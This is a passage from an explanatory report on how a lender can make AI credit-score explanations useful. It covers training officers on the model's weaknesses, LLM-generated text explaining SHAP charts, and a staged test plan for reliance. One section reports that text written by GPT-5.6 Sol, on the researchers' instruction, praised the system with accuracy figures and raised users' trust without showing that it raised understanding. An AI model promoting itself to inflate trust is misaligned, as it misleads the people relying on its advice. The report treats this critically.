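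### Teaching people where the AI is weak

People who see that an AI recommendation is uncertain still have to decide whether their own judgement is any better. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) found that showing the model's uncertainty with its recommendations improved neither people's decisions nor their mental models of the AI, compared with showing the recommendations alone. Adding guidance on what humans and the AI can each do made people significantly better at keeping their own answer when they should, and improved overall performance to some extent.

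In exploratory analyses, the difficulty and type of case seemed to affect performance, but numeracy and need for cognition did not. This is further evidence that readers' general skills may matter less than expected, at least for this kind of decision.

For the lender, such guidance might explain that the model compares thousands of repayment records more consistently than any officer can, but cannot determine why a payment was late. An officer who knows this has reason to override the score of a fruit grower who pays late every spring, but to leave most other scores alone.

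Other research supports this kind of teaching. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either alone if the people have learned about both sides' strengths and weaknesses. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes a 2019 finding that teams improved when people understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate than before.

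General lessons about how AI works have been less effective. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high-school seniors a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this share, and students who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions.

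In Rismani and colleagues' experiment with a writing assistant, a lesson on the mechanism instead led people to accept more faulty suggestions. The students became more suspicious and the writers apparently less so, but neither group got better at telling which suggestions to doubt.

General suspicion is costly when the AI is usually right. Suppose officers accept 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and a lesson lowers both figures by 10 points. If the model is right 80% of the time, their accuracy falls from

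$$0.8\times80+0.2\times50=74\%$$

to

$$0.8\times70+0.2\times60=68\%$$

They now reject more of the wrong advice, as the lesson intended, but they make more mistakes overall.

### Adding text that explains the chart

The lender could also leave the chart as it is and have a language model explain it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts of the kinds that SHAP, LIME and similar methods produce. Everyone saw each chart twice, once by itself and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text explained how to read the chart, interpreted the example and usually added an analogy.

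With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Almost all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. Both ratings rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools. An earlier experiment with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, had similar results.

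Truss and colleagues did not test whether the text helped anyone understand the charts or make better decisions, and they acknowledge that logical-sounding text may create only an illusion of understanding. People spent about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. Some may have read the text instead of studying the chart.

The text also promoted the AI. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end by explaining how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. Participants who saw a heatmap of a circuit board read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This chart had one of the two largest gains in trust. Reading that sentence could easily make a person trust the prediction more without helping them understand the heatmap.

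The Explanation Navigator trial had roughly the opposite result. People's test scores rose sharply, but they did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand. If Xuan and colleagues had measured only perceived ease, they would have concluded that their chatbot made no difference. A lender that wants to add text to its charts should therefore have someone check the text against the model, remove any praise of the system and test readers on what the chart leaves out.

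### Should the lender change the explanation, the reader or the job?

Researchers disagree about what to do when readers lack the knowledge an explanation requires. Some want to tailor explanations to different readers, some want to train the readers, and others would give the task to people who already have the skills.

The case for tailoring is strongest for the applicant, because she reads only one letter, the lender cannot train her, and nobody can take her place. An explanation that suits one group of readers could also be useless or harmful for another. Daneshjou and Ghassemi (2025) report experiments on AI-assisted diagnosis of skin conditions with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, every kind of explanation made the lay people more accurate, largely because they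 deferred to the AI, while the physicians did best when they saw only the prediction.

Tailoring takes a lot of work, though, because the lender has to write, check and test every version. The lender would also have to know each applicant's skills, which are hard to test. Nimmo and colleagues found few differences among lay users that would justify the effort. Two applicants with the same score might also receive different letters, and the simpler letter might leave out a detail the applicant needed to contest the decision.

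The lender can avoid most of these drawbacks by tailoring the explanation to the reader's question instead of to the reader. The Explanation Navigator does this without measuring anyone's numeracy or knowledge of AI. In a printed letter, the lender could use headings such as "What lowered your score" and "What would have raised it", so that every applicant receives the same letter and can find the part she needs.

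*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes another kind of tailoring, in which the AI adds reasons for its advice when the user's trust is low. The user then has to wait 15 seconds before deciding. The aim is to stop people from rejecting good advice, but reasons for bad advice may be just as persuasive, so the experiment also measures whether people accept more wrong advice.

Training makes more sense for loan officers, who read explanations every day. An hour spent learning what −8 means helps them with thousands of applications, and the lender already has a legal duty to support its staff's AI literacy. But training takes up officers' time and must be repeated for new staff. Officers may also forget the lesson, or a new model may make it obsolete. The results with students and writers suggest that the lesson should cover this model's charts and typical mistakes, not AI in general.

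If the lender already has skilled people, assigning the task to them works immediately. HospiMedica reports that the clinicians resisted wrong advice better than the lay people did, although the two groups had different tasks. But skilled people may also reject good advice, as the tutors studied by Chen and colleagues did more often than crowdworkers. Someone with lending experience may also misread a SHAP chart as badly as anyone else.

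The lender does not need a specialist for every file. In the earlier example, the model was right for 95% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones, who made up 20% of the total. Out of every 100 applications, it therefore gets

$$80\times0.05=4\quad\text{and}\quad20\times0.40=8$$

wrong in the two groups. If officers who know small businesses handle the self-employed applicants, they will see two-thirds of the model's mistakes while reading only a fifth of the files. This helps only if they judge these cases better than the model does, and the lender can find that out by having them decide some past applications without the score.

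### A test plan for the loan officer

The lender can test its officers in five stages. The table gives an example of each and a response to poor results.

| Test | Example | If officers do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Skills check | A short numeracy test, and "What does the −8 compare?" | Reword the numbers or teach officers to read the chart |
| Questions the chart does and does not answer | "Which input lowered her score most?" and "What would a sixth loan do?" | Refute the misreading and add a second explanation |
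| Error prediction | "Out of 100 self-employed applicants, how many does the model get right?" | Teach the model's record for each type of applicant |
| Reliance trial | Approve or refuse past applicants whose outcomes the lender knows | Look at the earlier results for the cause |
| Retest | The same tests after an update | Correct the training and the explanations |

The skills check takes a few minutes and should come first, before officers learn anything from the other tests. It is meant to explain later mistakes, not to exclude anyone.

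For the chart questions, the lender should use applicants the officers have not seen before and remove any help from the screen, as in the Explanation Navigator trial. It should report scores for the two kinds of question separately. With equal numbers of each, an officer who always chooses "cannot tell" would score 50% overall despite getting every question of one kind wrong. Repeating some questions a month later with different applicants would show whether the correction lasted.

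Questions about predicting errors should use individual cases as well as percentages. The lender could describe a salaried applicant and a fruit grower with the same late payments and ask officers which score is more likely to be wrong. It should also ask why, since an officer can choose the right applicant for the wrong reason.

In the reliance trial, the lender can randomly give half the officers the current screen and half the corrected one. It then compares how often each group accepts wrong advice, which Raees and Papangelis call over-reliance, and how often each rejects right advice, or under-reliance. The lender should not just add the two rates, because the sum can hide a change in accuracy. In the example of the lesson that made officers suspicious, over-reliance fell from 50% to 40% and under-reliance rose from 20% to 30%, so the sum stayed at 70%, but accuracy dropped by six percentage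 points. The lender also needs to decide before the trial how much worse it is to approve a borrower who defaults than to turn away one who would have repaid.

The earlier tests help the lender interpret a poor result in this trial. Officers who misread the chart need a better explanation. Those who read it correctly but cannot predict the model's errors need to learn its track record. If officers can do both and still accept most of the wrong advice, the cause may be time pressure from having forty applications to finish that day, which better explanations and training will not fix.

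Retesting matters because an update can make correct knowledge wrong. Suppose a new version of the model is right for 98% of salaried applicants and 48% of self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is still

$$0.8\times98+0.2\times48=88\%$$

so a lender that monitors only this figure will see no change. But officers who had correctly learned to expect 60% for the self-employed now overestimate the model by 12 points on the cases where it most needs checking.

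The lender can easily check whether the chart questions need repeating by running the old test applicants through the new model. If the right answers have changed, the officers need new training and the letters need new wording. In the earlier example of an interaction, extra loans lowered a punctual applicant's score under the old model and raised it under the new one, so an officer who had passed every test on the old model would give that applicant the wrong advice.
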